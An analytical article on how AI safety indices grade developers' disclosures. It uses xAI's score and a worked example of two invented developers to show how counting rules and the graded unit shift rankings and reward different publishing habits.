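The questions explain more of xAI's F in the AI Safety Index. Risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, three of the six domains, mostly concern what a company has tested, promised or published. xAI got a D-, D and D in these, and an F in each of the others. If only these three domains counted, its average would be about 0.9, a D-. It would probably move from seventh place to fifth, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but it would still be well behind Meta, at about 1.4.

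xAI also left real gaps. The Future of Life Institute found nothing in its documentation on how well Grok 4.1 could carry out AI research, a subject that the other four companies in the table all covered for their flagships. Changing the document rule wouldn't fill that gap unless xAI had published the tests somewhere else.

### The closest thing to a controlled test

The best way to isolate the effect of the document rule would be to grade the same companies twice, with the same questions, models and dates, and change only which documents count. None of the indices in the first table publishes such a comparison. SaferAI changed its rule between 2024 and 2025, from all public documents to frameworks alone, but companies also changed their frameworks during that time.

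The Stanford index's 2024 edition comes closest to answering this, because Bommasani and colleagues marked which facts the companies had disclosed for the first time. If those facts hadn't counted, AI21 Labs would have lost about half of its 75 points, while OpenAI would have lost almost none.

So the same rule change can change one company's score a lot and another's very little. But this comparison keeps the graded unit fixed. An invented example makes it easier to see how the unit and the document rule work together.

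### Two invented developers

Suppose developers A and B each have a flagship model and two smaller ones, and a grader looks for ten items of information about each model. The information is equally good wherever it appears. A document counts only for the models it covers, so A's smaller models get no credit for what A writes about its flagship.

| Item | A's flagship | A's two smaller models | B's flagship | B's two smaller models |
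|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological tests | Card | Card | Card | Card |
| Cyber tests | Card | Card | Card | Card |
| Safeguards for users | Card | Card | Card | Card |
| Tests of autonomous behavior | Card | None | Card | Card |
| How testers drew out abilities | Card | None | Card | Card |
| Outside tests | Card | None | Blog post | None |
| Protection of the weights | Card | None | Risk report | Risk report |
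| Use inside the company | Card | None | Risk report | Risk report |
| Overall judgement of risk | Card | None | Risk report | Risk report |
| Past incidents | None | None | None | None |

Company A has written a thorough card for its flagship and short cards for its other models. Company B treats its models more evenly. Its three cards cover five items each, a company-wide risk report adds three more for every model, and a blog post adds one for the flagship.

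| Rule | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship, card only | 9 | 5 | A leads by 4 |
| Flagship, all documents | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| Mean over models, cards only | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| Mean over models, all documents | 5 | 8.3 | B leads by 3.3 |

Neither developer publishes or withdraws anything between the first row and the last. A still goes from a large lead to a large deficit.

When the grader counts every document about each flagship, B gains three items from the risk report and one from the blog post. A gains nothing because its system card already contains everything it has disclosed about its flagship. The two flagships now tie at 9, and readers can find the same nine kinds of information about each.

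If the grader instead keeps to cards but averages over all the models, A falls from 9 to (9 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 5. B stays at 5, since its cards all cover the same number of items. The companies now tie, even though someone using A's flagship can find nine items in its card and someone using one of A's smaller models can find only three. B's users can find five items whichever model they use.

Changing both rules gives B a mean of (9 + 8 + 8) / 3, or about 8.3. The risk report adds three items to every model's score, which raises the mean by three. The blog post covers only one of the three models, so it raises the mean by a third of an item. A stays at 5 because its smaller models have no documents besides their short cards.

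The effect of the document rule depends on the unit being graded. Counting all documents gives B 4 more items if the grader looks only at the flagship model, but 3.3 more if the grader averages over models. Even a grader with perfect information about both developers would have to choose a unit before calculating this effect.

If a company's score were that of its lowest-scoring model, A would get 3 whichever documents counted, while B would get 5 from cards alone and 8 from all documents. If the grader counted only cards and whatever they cited exactly, B's score would depend on its cards' citations. For example, if each card cited the relevant sections of the risk report but the flagship's card didn't mention the blog post, B would get 8 both for its flagship and on average.

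Company A could also benefit from a sensible carry-over rule. If A stated in its flagship card that the same security protections applied to all its models, a grader could reasonably credit the smaller models for that item. Their scores would rise from 3 to 4, and A's mean to about 5.7. With unlimited carry-over, every model from A would get 9 without any new disclosure about the smaller ones.

The mean also depends on how many models a developer offers. If A had one smaller model instead of two, its mean from all documents would be 6, and with four it would be 4.2. A could therefore raise its score by withdrawing a model it had documented badly, which might be good for safety but wouldn't tell readers anything new.

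These numbers are deliberately extreme, so they can't show how much real scores would change. But companies do publish in both ways. OpenAI's long system card for GPT-6 Astra resembles the card for A's flagship, while Anthropic's mix of system cards and company-wide risk reports is closer to B's approach.

### Which publishing habits gain?

| Rule | Habit that gains most |
|---|---|
| Flagship, card only | Writing one very thorough card for the main model |
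| Flagship, any public document | Publishing a lot about the main model, in any form, before the cut-off |
| Mean over models, cards only | Writing a full card for every model and repeating shared information in each |
| Mean over models, any public document | Publishing company-wide reports that cover every model |
| Safety framework only | Making firm and specific promises |
| Company writes the report | Giving staff time to answer every question |
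| Credit only for disclosure at release | Finishing the documentation before the launch |

Several of these habits help readers. A company that finishes its documentation before launch lets customers read it when they decide whether to use the model. A full card for every model helps people who choose a smaller one because it is cheaper. But a company can follow some of these habits without disclosing anything new.

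If only system cards count, B could copy three passages from its risk report into each of its cards. Its flagship score and mean score would both rise from 5 to 8. Readers who open only the card would benefit, but B would have disclosed nothing new.

When any public document counts, moving text between documents doesn't change a company's score. A would have to publish more about its smaller models to raise its mean. If it wrote a company-wide report covering weight security, internal use and overall risk, each smaller model would go from 3 items to 6, and the mean would rise from 5 to 7. Its flagship score would stay at 9, because the flagship's system card already covers those subjects. Grading only the flagship would therefore give A no reason to write the report.

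This rule could make company-wide reports too attractive. One sentence that covers 20 models could earn 20 points in a grader's table, while a detailed test of one model earns a single point. This is fair for a security policy that applies to all 20, but if the sentence claims that all of them are bad at planning cyberattacks, the grader should want evidence about each model.

A company's standing also depends on whether the grader counts late publications. In the example, B's blog post earns its point even if it appears months after the flagship, as long as it precedes the cut-off. If the grader counted only what was public on release day, the late post wouldn't count and B would get 8 for its flagship, as long as the risk report was already out and covered the new model. A company that writes risk reports on a fixed schedule could easily fail to meet that condition when it releases a model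 between reports. It would do better if the grader waited for the next report, while a company that puts everything in a card at launch would do equally well under either rule.
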